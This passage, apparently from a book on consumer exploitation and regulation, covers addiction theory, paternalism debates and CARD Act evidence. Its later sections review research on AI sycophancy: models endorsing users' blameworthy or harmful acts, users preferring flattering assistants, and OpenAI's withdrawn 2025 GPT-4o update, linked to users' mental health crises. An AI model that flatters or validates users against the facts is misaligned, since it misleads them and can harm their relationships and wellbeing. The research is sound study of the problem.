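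In the 2021 version of their paper, Ben-David and colleagues write that specialised funds appeared as competition between ETF companies grew more intense. Competition could explain this, because once rivals have driven the fee on a broad index fund close to cost, another broad fund earns very little, while a fund for a fashionable theme can still charge more. The timing alone doesn't prove that competition was the cause, since investors' enthusiasm for themes may have grown too. But the same industry now sells both cheap funds and fashionable ones, and low fees on the first don't protect people who buy the second. An investor who compares expense ratios would still overlook most of the 30 per cent loss.

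## Consumer sovereignty and the case against protecting consumers

Index funds won more than half of the American market although no law banned expensive funds. A critic of regulation could conclude that investors in the expensive funds were getting what they wanted, so nobody exploited them, or that sellers did exploit them but lawmakers would have made things worse. People often confuse these two claims, which need different evidence. The first requires showing that buyers would stand by their purchases on reflection, and the second requires comparing outcomes with and without a rule.

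People who deny exploitation usually appeal to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices are the standard for judging an economy.

### Wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked this principle by asking where wants come from. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued roughly as follows:

1. In a rich society, many wants exist only because firms make and advertise the goods that satisfy them.
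2. A want that depends on production in this way can't show that the production is urgent.
3. So a rich society has no urgent need for more of these goods and could spend more on public services.

In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. The man is right to look for shirts if the demons come on their own, but if he cultivated them himself, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

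Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agrees with Galbraith that we learn many of our wants from others but denies that this makes them unimportant. He thinks our inborn wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody wrote novels, and if learned wants were unimportant, all art would be too. He concedes that Galbraith would have a point if producers could deliberately determine what people want, but argues that each producer competes with all the others for the same customer, who can still choose among their offers.

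Hayek is right about novels, but competition protects a customer only if the competitors try to influence her in different ways. The three casinos competing for Mollie all offer her slot machines. They don't need to coordinate, because they have all found the same weakness.

Evolved rewards are also a problem for Galbraith's argument. The taste for sweetness is inborn, so by his test a soft drink would meet a more urgent want than *Emma* does. Whether a want is innate or learned is a poor guide to whether satisfying it does any good.

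### Addicts who plan ahead

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction. They call a product addictive if using it now makes people want it more later. The theory assumes that users know this, weigh the later consequences without giving extra weight to the present, and carry out their plans. On this account, an addict has chosen her whole path, including the addiction, and the seller hasn't exploited her.

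Suppose Hana considers smoking over the next five years. She would gain 10 units of enjoyment in the first year and lose 1 unit, on balance, in each later year she smokes. Quitting would mean a one-time loss of 6 units. She ends up with 10 − 4 = 6 units if she smokes throughout, 4 if she quits after a year, and none if she never starts, so she starts and doesn't stop. In the fourth year she may truthfully say that she wishes she had never started, even though she chose the best plan, because the enjoyment is over and she is still losing units.

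The theory is a useful warning against treating every regretful addict as a victim. It also explains why smokers might cut down on hearing that cigarette taxes will rise next year, though smokers with weak self-control who look ahead could do the same.

Whether people will pay to restrain themselves is a better test. Hana would never pay for a lock on the cigarette cupboard, since she smokes only when smoking is her best remaining option. Yet most people in the phone experiment gave up money to keep their time limits, and many payday borrowers wanted extra motivation to avoid the loans, although both groups predicted their own behaviour fairly well on average. So many people seem to foresee their behaviour, as Becker and Murphy claim, but they don't seem generally able to act on that foresight.

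Their defenders can point out that many people in the phone experiment wouldn't give up anything for limits, and that phones and loans differ from cigarettes. Rational addiction may describe some users of any product well, but it can't show that all of a particular industry's customers are like Hana.

### Opportunities instead of preferences

Sugden defends markets without assuming that consumers are rational. If people have no settled preferences beneath their choices, an observer who claims to serve their true preferences is inventing those preferences. People can still want the opportunity to buy whatever they turn out to want, at a price that some seller will accept. Free entry tends to provide these opportunities, because new sellers can profit by serving customers whom others have missed. Competitive markets therefore serve people well even if their preferences are inconsistent.

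By this standard, a diner whose choice between cake and fruit depends on which comes first on the counter is well served if both are available, and nobody has to work out which he really prefers. Sunstein has argued that Hayek's ideas support behavioural policy, but Sugden (2023), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, replies that Sunstein relies on an idea of rationality that Hayek consistently criticised.

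Hidden charges are hard to reconcile with this defence of markets. A hotel guest could have come by taxi, but that opportunity is of little use to her if she doesn't know about the parking fee. A rule that requires hotels to disclose the fee lets her use that opportunity, so someone who cares about opportunity has reason to support it.

Mollie's case is harder for Sugden because a fourth casino would add to her opportunities, and she wants fewer. We could count the power to bind herself as another opportunity, but if she binds herself on Monday, she loses the opportunity to gamble on Friday. Somebody has to decide whether her preference on Monday may override her preference on Friday, and the long-run standard for judging Nora has the same problem.

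### Officials who make mistakes

Critics can grant that sellers exploit people and still oppose a remedy, because the officials who design it are human too. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, goes further and argues that the more error-prone people are, the worse government decisions become relative to private ones. He gives three reasons:

- Consumers have more at stake in their own purchases than an official does.
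- A firm may find it cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of consumers.
- Voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote rarely decides an election.

The first can be put in numbers. Suppose a product does L dollars more harm than good, and buyers can improve their chance P of learning this by making an effort that costs K(P). Before looking into it, they think it equally likely that the product is worth buying. A buyer keeps investigating until a little more certainty costs as much as it is worth to her:

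K′(P) = ½L

An official who decides for her, and cares about her losses only a fraction β as much as she does, stops at a lower probability Q:

K′(Q) = ½βL

If L is 120 dollars, K′(P) is 100P and β is a half, the buyer has a 60 per cent chance of learning the truth, and the official has a 30 per cent chance.

But the official makes one decision for many people. If he cares about each of 1,000 buyers a hundredth as much as they care about themselves, he has ten times as much reason as any one buyer to gather information. Glaeser acknowledges this advantage, but says it exists because information is useful to everyone once somebody has found it, not because of paternalism itself. A government could publish what it learns and leave the decision to buyers.

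To support the claim about misleading officials, he notes that all American lobbying cost $1.56 billion in 2000, while the drug company Pfizer alone spent $2.96 billion on advertising in 2004. He admits that these totals don't measure the cost of changing one more mind, and that a government with several independent branches is harder to sway.

He calculates that even a voter who wildly overestimates her influence, believing she has a 5 per cent chance of deciding an election, has a twentieth of a shopper's incentive to learn the facts. Majority voting can correct individual mistakes or magnify them. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is almost certainly right. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is almost certainly wrong, and the rule it chooses imposes the mistake on everyone.

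Glaeser's models assume that people err because they believe something false, so they apply to Ann, who misunderstands the slot machine. Carl already knows the odds, so he has nothing to learn, even when more is at stake. For self-control problems, Glaeser thinks the best response is to make it easier for people to bind themselves, which he doesn't call paternalism because it adds to their choices.

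The article *Expert Paternalism* acknowledges that experts have biases too, but argues that most evidence shows they make better decisions than laypeople. It also argues that capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is less of a concern than people usually assume. Neither side's general claim is enough to predict how a given agency will behave. The auditors in Gujarat had expertise all along, but they reported pollution truthfully only when factories stopped choosing and paying them.

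### What a regulator would have to know

*The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman 2009) argues that even honest, unbiased officials who were immune to lobbying would not know enough to protect consumers well. They would need to know what people truly prefer, how large each bias is, how biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, how a policy would change those efforts, and how much all of this varies from person to person.

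Rizzo and Whitman (2021) point out in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that a man who eats dessert every weekend may look as if he keeps breaking his diet, even though weekend desserts are part of his plan. Someone who gives too much weight to the present may also be too optimistic about what exercise will do for her, and the optimism may be the only thing that gets her to the gym. In one study they cite, 29 per cent of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, but 37 per cent gave it too little. A tax that corrects the first group would push the second further from what they want.

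In *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein proposes that officials learn from people who choose under good conditions, such as those who are well informed or who choose actively instead of accepting a default. Rizzo and Whitman reply that informed people often differ from uninformed ones in other ways. Better-paid workers know more about pensions, for instance, but a poorly paid worker who knew just as much might still need the money now. They accuse Sunstein of assuming that officials already have the knowledge they need, when the difficulty is how to get it.

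Their argument is strong against a tax meant to bring everyone's sugar consumption to the right level, but much weaker against rules that require businesses to disclose hidden charges. An official who requires a hotel to show its parking fee doesn't need to know how much any guest likes parking, only that guests would rather know the price than not. The case against stopping exploitation therefore depends on the remedy as well as on the regulator.

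### The CARD Act

Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act, or CARD Act, in 2009. From February 2010, banks could charge a fee for exceeding the credit limit only if the cardholder had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, the act also limited late fees, and banks cut them from about 40 dollars to 25, or to 35 if the cardholder had also paid late in the previous six months.

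Critics predicted that banks would recover the money elsewhere. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues tested this in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using monthly data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, although banks market the two similarly and check the owner's personal credit score for both. Fees and interest on the two kinds of card had moved in parallel before the act, so if fees on consumer cards then fell further than fees on business cards, the recession and recovery are unlikely to be the reason.

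| | Credit score below 660 | Credit score of 660 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly fees, as a share of the debt | 5.3 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Fall in yearly fees per account | $57.69 | $7.59 |

Across all accounts, cardholders' costs fell by 1.6 per cent of the amount borrowed. Americans owed 744 billion dollars on credit cards in early 2010, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the saving at 11.9 billion dollars a year.

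They found no offsetting rise in interest charges. Their best estimate of the offset is about zero, though the data can't exclude one of up to 61 per cent, which would have left borrowers with about 39 cents of every dollar saved. They found no fall in credit limits either, but the estimates for new accounts are too imprecise to exclude a meaningful drop. The data end about two years after the main rules took effect, so they don't show whether banks later added new charges or left the market.

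Rizzo and Whitman warn that people control themselves less when the state does it for them. But cardholders here paid late no more often after the penalty shrank. Over-limit fees almost disappeared, though banks still let many customers exceed their limits. Either few customers agreed to the fee when asked, or few banks thought it worth asking. Both explanations suggest the fee had depended on customers not having to consent.

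The result is strong evidence against the general claim that intervention does worse, but it comes from a market where competition was incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in a perfectly competitive market, a cut in one fee must raise another price by the same amount. In the hotel example, a legal cap on the parking fee leads hotels to charge more for the room. Naive guests then pay 10 dollars less in total, while sophisticated guests lose their 5-dollar advantage. A cap in such a market mostly moves money between customers, so supporters have to defend it as redistribution.

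### A disclosure that did almost nothing

The CARD Act also required monthly statements to show how long a debt would take to clear with only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this saved borrowers at most 57 million dollars a year, about 0.5 per cent of what the fee limits saved. Many customers may never have seen the figures, because people who bank online seldom open their statements.

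Rizzo and Whitman also describe a more careful disclosure, an experiment by Allcott and Knittel in which car buyers learned what they would spend on fuel, in concrete terms such as trips to Hawaii, and had to pass a quiz on it. The information had no detectable effect on which cars they bought. Perhaps the buyers cared more about legroom and acceleration, or had forgotten the figures before they reached the dealer. A failed disclosure is therefore weak grounds for a stricter rule, since people may already have been choosing the cars they wanted.

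Some light measures do harm, as the British experiment on automatic minimum payments did when it led to more missed payments.

### Lighter remedies and bans

The remedies differ in whom they can help and in what they cost people who like the product as it is.

| Remedy | Whom it can help | Cost to satisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ann, who lacks a fact | Almost none |
| Consent before each kind of charge | Ben, who overlooks one | A few seconds |
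| Cooling-off period | People whose urge fades within days | Some delay |
| Self-chosen limit | Carl, if every seller enforces it | None, unless they set one |
| Ban on the product | Everyone it harms | All the enjoyment it gave them |

A cooling-off period lets buyers cancel within a few days. It suits a gym contract signed under pressure, but it can't undo a lost bet or food already eaten, so in those cases the delay has to come before the person bets or eats. The phone experiment used this kind of advance delay by making any change to a limit take effect the next day.

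Self-chosen limits avoid most of the knowledge problem, because each person decides how much is too much. But a gambler who is barred from one casino at their own request can go to another, so a government may have to make all casinos honour a single self-exclusion list. The law would then enforce the gambler's own decision rather than an official's.

Glaeser distrusts mild measures because official persuasion is hard to monitor, whereas anyone can see a tax or a ban and vote against it. He adds that persuasion can stigmatise people who continue the discouraged behaviour and may build support for later coercion, as he thinks happened with cigarettes. Rizzo and Whitman see the same drift towards coercion in Sunstein, who began by recommending measures that people could decline and now defends some mandates and bans.

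Suppose 100 people play an online slot game. Ninety get 20 dollars a month more in pleasure than they spend, while ten lose control and end up 150 dollars a month worse off. Each month, a ban would save the ten a total of 1,500 dollars and cost the ninety 1,800. If half of the ten would accept an effective limit, offering one would save 750 dollars and cost the others nothing. But if the harm to each of the ten were 400 dollars, the ban would save 4,000 and the limit only 2,000, so the ban would do more good even after subtracting the ninety's loss of 1,800. An official needs to know roughly how much harm the game does before choosing the ban, but can offer the limit without knowing.

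## Whether users reward AI assistants that flatter them

The harm from bad advice is harder to add up than a gambler's losses. Suppose Omar skips his sister's birthday dinner to watch football, and she stops speaking to him. He asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT whether he was wrong, and it tells him that everybody needs time for themselves and that his sister is overreacting. Omar feels better and opens the same assistant the next day. If most people are like Omar, a developer whose assistant advises users to apologise will lose them to one whose assistant takes their side.

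In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests support. It may appeal to an evolved desire for approval, since an assistant's support can feel like a friend's but brings none of a friend's help. The evolutionary link is still a guess, because studies of sycophancy measure how people respond to approval, not where that desire came from.

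### How often models take the user's side

AI assistants run on language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. In one common test of sycophancy, researchers ask a model a factual question and then ask "Are you sure?" to see whether it abandons a correct answer. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed five kinds of test in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025) and found that none of the studies asked people whether the replies seemed sycophantic to them. They suggest that studies that don't ask this use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias".

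Tests of factual agreement also miss cases like Omar's. If he writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that he did what was right for him, it has contradicted his words and still told him what he hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal *Science*, call this social sycophancy. They tested 11 models on three collections of text:

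- 3,027 requests for advice, with replies by other people
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the forum had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

Human replies to the requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was higher by 48, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87 per cent. The models cleared 51 per cent of the posters whom the forum had blamed, and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful or dishonest acts. The Decoder describes a forum post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

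These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its replies to the requests for advice, so the 87 per cent describes less than a third of those replies. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern with other ways of counting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer ones.

### Quarrels and the wish to come back

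Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a forum post and read a reply that either sided with them or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted the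 supposed human more than the supposed AI, but the flattery swayed both groups equally.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the flattery that does harm also brings users back. But their experiments compared a supportive assistant with a harshly critical one. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Omar would probably prefer almost any other reply. A real competitor might tell him that he was entitled to his evening but should have warned his sister. The experiments had no neutral assistant, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

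### A choice of three assistants

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. One supported the user's views, one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

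People who chose the flattering assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said its advice was objective.

Not every developer has to supply the style that most users prefer. In this experiment, 227 of the 500 people preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them, and a developer could stay in business by serving customers like these. Sunstein expects markets to divide this way between sophisticated buyers and phools. But the people who most need to hear criticism may not be the ones who choose it, and we can't determine from this experiment whether they are.

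In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose subjects where support for a bad decision could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the flattering one became more inclined to treat it as an alternative to friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

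Users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Feeling understood by another person usually comes with other benefits, such as being more open to the possibility of being wrong, but the researchers found no such benefits here. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a cue of approval without its usual benefit. However, the effects are small, and three weeks is a short time to look for benefits.

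The experiment provides little evidence about whether flattery keeps customers, because the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing. About 16 per cent of the people with an assistant dropped out, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three assistants.

### Thirty decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a bank account and shares, and how much tax somebody owed. Most of the decisions involved real payments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an AI assistant for about three minutes. The ordinary version of the assistant imitated products like ChatGPT,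 and the extra-flattering version was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised favoured the user's leaning, yet it moved people towards the middle. For example, if people who lean towards generosity would give a stranger 1 dollar more than people who lean towards keeping the money, a conversation with the assistant would narrow that gap to about 79 cents, assuming this decision followed the average. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen.

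The likely reason is that 38 per cent of the arguments still pointed the other way. Someone who leans towards generosity has probably thought less about the case against it, so even a few opposing arguments can be new to them. People also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer after talking to the ordinary assistant.

The extra-flattering assistant raised supporting arguments 77 per cent of the time, and its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who had decided alone. The extra flattery therefore cancelled the benefit of advice but didn't make choices more extreme. It also made people more certain of their answers than the ordinary assistant did and improved their accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy wasn't always statistically significant. Users who judge advice by how confident it makes them feel would therefore choose the extra-flattering assistant,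 even though it is the worse adviser.

But extra flattery didn't make users more likely to choose a chatbot again. After each conversation, participants could ask for the same chatbot or a different one in a future task, and the researchers carried out the choice for 1 per cent of them. About 65 per cent asked for the same one. Extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could well be chance, and slightly lowered ratings of usefulness and enjoyment. Using the newer of two OpenAI models raised the share by more than 5 points. For these choices, a developer would gain far more from a better model than from more flattery.

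### Why the answers differ

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quarrels | Personal situations | Mostly economic decisions |
| Alternative to the flattering assistant | One that condemns the user | One neutral, one challenging | One with ordinary flattery |
| Measure of demand | Stated intention to return | Choice among three after brief chats | Request for a chatbot, sometimes carried out |
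| Result | Flattery preferred | Flattery preferred by 54.6% | Extra flattery slightly less popular |

The three results can all be true if people like some flattery but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already be close to the level that users like best. Their ordinary assistant was already flattering, so their experiment shows the effect of adding flattery, not of removing it. Ibrahim and colleagues stripped approving language from their neutral assistant's replies, so it was probably less agreeable than anything on sale. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering update in 2025 also fits the idea of a limit.

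The choice of comparison may affect the measured harm as well as the demand. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering and neutral assistants on interpersonal conflicts in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the flattering assistant didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that part of the drop they found in willingness to apologise came from comparing flattery with blame.

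People also want different things from the same assistant. When Omar asks about his sister, he may resemble the New York car owner who wants a pass, but when he asks about his tax, he wants the right figure. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to consult the assistant on complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less eager on moral ones. This is encouraging, though few people are lonely or in the middle of a quarrel during an hour of paid decisions.

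Asking people whether they would return is a weak test because their answer doesn't commit them to anything. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made a choice that had a 1 per cent chance of taking effect, and they would have received only another few minutes with a chatbot. I think the subject and the comparison explain more of the disagreement than the incentives do, but no single experiment here varies all three.

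### What developers supply

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the models on the market were becoming more sycophantic. They sent 54 other models from eight companies 60 standard opening messages, covering both leanings on each of the 30 decisions. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the extra-flattering one.

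The earliest models flattered a little less than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward but not statistically distinguishable from flat. At that pace, models would take about ten years to flatter as much as the extra-flattering assistant. This counts against the idea that developers are competing to flatter users, at least on economic questions.

The study is weaker evidence about the products people use every day. The researchers gave every model the same standing instructions and scored only its first reply, whereas a finished app has its own instructions and may remember the user. They also counted replies that contained no arguments, about a quarter of the total, as evenly balanced, which makes the models look more balanced than their arguments were.

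A flat trend doesn't show that competition protects users either. All 54 models leaned the same way, as did those that Cheng and colleagues tested on advice. If 45 per cent of users would rather have a neutral or challenging assistant, we might expect some developer to supply one by default. Perhaps these users can get one by asking, or perhaps most of them prefer it only slightly and wouldn't switch for it.

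### Warmth and flattery

A developer can make an assistant more sycophantic without meaning to. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier paper in *Nature* (2026) by three of them, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A company that trains for warmth because users like a friendly tone might also get an assistant that agrees more with users' mistakes.

Yet a friendly tone seems fairly harmless in itself. Cheng and colleagues wrote the same replies in a warm style and a machine-like style, and the style made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or whether they wanted to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than compliments did. A developer could build an assistant that speaks kindly and still tells Omar to ring his sister, as long as training can separate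 warmth from agreement.

### What users say when they notice

Compliments are also the form of flattery that users spot most easily. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Replies that opened with praise for an ordinary question irritated many users. Others tested the assistant. One person who relied on it for a start-up fed it weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed.

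Like Klein and Leffler's customers, these people notice the fault, blame the right seller and tell others. But many keep using the assistant after writing instructions telling it to be critical. The seller keeps them as customers, just as a hotel keeps a guest who knows about the parking fee and comes by taxi.

Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought and valued affirming replies, and the researchers therefore argue against removing sycophancy altogether. Other users compared their attachment to an addiction. Such concerns appeared in about 1.4 per cent of the discussion, but the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and counted themes by keyword, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common the problem is among users.

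The forum's users also don't represent everybody. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that participants called the flattering assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. To detect the flattery, Omar would have to notice arguments the assistant never raised, which is much harder than noticing that it called his question brilliant.

### What a long test would have to show

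None of these experiments followed unpaid users for months to see whether they stayed. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings from a single session miss delayed results such as regret, growing reliance and progress towards a person's goals. They want developers to offer an optional mode designed and evaluated for long-term wellbeing.

To test whether users reward flattery, a developer could randomly assign its ordinary users to the present version of its assistant, a less flattering one or a more flattering one, all using the same underlying model. It would then record who was still using the assistant, or paying for it, after six months or a year. If 60 per cent of users stayed with the less flattering version and 62 per cent with the present one, the developer would need more than 9,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

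The length of the test matters because the short-run answer can be wrong. At the European newspaper, automatic renewal helped at first but left fewer subscribers after 20 months. Flattery might also help at first and then lose subscribers, if users slowly discover that the advice is poor. It might equally become more profitable, since the feeling of being understood grew over three weeks. The developer would also have to measure personal and practical conversations separately, because an average could hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

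Retention alone wouldn't show whether users benefit, since people also return to things they wish they could give up. The researchers would need to ask later whether users had followed the advice and regretted it, and whether Omar and his sister were speaking again. They could then show each user how the versions answer the same question and let the user choose one for the coming months. If people who had stayed with the flattering version chose the plainer one, the extra revenue from the flattering version would fit the definition of exploitation. If they kept the flattering version after seeing both, it would be hard to say that the developer had exploited them.

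A test at one company would measure only what that company gains while its rivals keep flattering users. StubHub's experiment with showing fees late in the purchase had the same limit. To learn whether the whole industry could flatter less without losing users, researchers would need several developers to reduce flattery at the same time.

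## How competition shapes what AI developers build

In April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of ChatGPT on its users. The version users liked best flattered them so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### How approval gets into a model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by first training a language model further on examples of ideal replies. It then gives the model prompts, scores the replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

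The weights a developer gives to quality and approval can determine whether a model flatters people. Suppose an honest reply to Omar, who missed his sister's birthday dinner, scores 9 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent and approval for 20, the honest reply wins by 8.0 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering assistant.

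Approval also influences which trained version OpenAI releases. The company gives a promising version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much they use it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

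Public leaderboards such as LM Arena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their replies to a rival's, put outside pressure on developers. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model competition between developers who spend money on abilities such as mathematics and coding to win more of these comparisons. Developers with similar methods can end up with similar models, while those with different advantages can stay different. In data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, the leading models became more closely matched, but developers kept some of their own strengths.

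The study is about abilities, but the same reasoning suggests that all developers will supply flattery if judges like it and every developer can produce it about equally easily. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit that prediction, since all 54 models they tested favoured the user's side.

### The April 2025 update

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other managers received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. At the time, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, they added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

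OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team felt something was off.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the users' favourable response.

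OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic, a rival developer, created such a test in 2022. A test makes a bad result harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, though a company may still not act on it.

OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

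OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later reported that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more.

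Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases don't show how often flattery caused a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway, but they are a reason to take chatbot flattery seriously.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman promised to accommodate them, and customers can now choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

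### What the users punished

Turley's message is a very good example of the pressure that Akerlof and Shiller describe on firms that hold back. A company had made its product less flattering, and one of its managers connected that product with the company's rivals and the need for more daily use.

But the message doesn't show that OpenAI went back to heavy flattery, and competition wasn't the only pressure. The company also had to justify its valuation to investors, as a monopolist might have to. The complaints about GPT-5 don't show how many people left because of its tone.

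Reputational pressure did work against HH. Users noticed the fault, knew which company was responsible, told others and could easily switch to another assistant, as Klein and Leffler's theory requires. The company responded in two days.

It worked much less well against GG, which stayed in place for more than three months. Subtle flattery is harder to spot than praise for soggy cereal, just as mild dark patterns provoked less anger than aggressive ones. A company that responds only to complaints would therefore reduce flattery until most people stop noticing it, which may still be too much for Omar.

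The favourable tests and the angry reaction could both be accurate. Suppose 60 per cent of users slightly prefer a flattering version, 30 per cent don't care, and 10 per cent hate it and write most of the posts about it. The flattering version would still win a test that counts preferences. Neither the test nor the posts measure whether the assistant gives good advice.

### When rival biases cancel out

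More competitors might still protect users if they are biased in different ways. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026). In one version of their model, each developer cares about what the user does, and its interests differ from hers. All the developers commit to how their assistants will behave, and the user then works out which assistant would serve her best and uses only that one.

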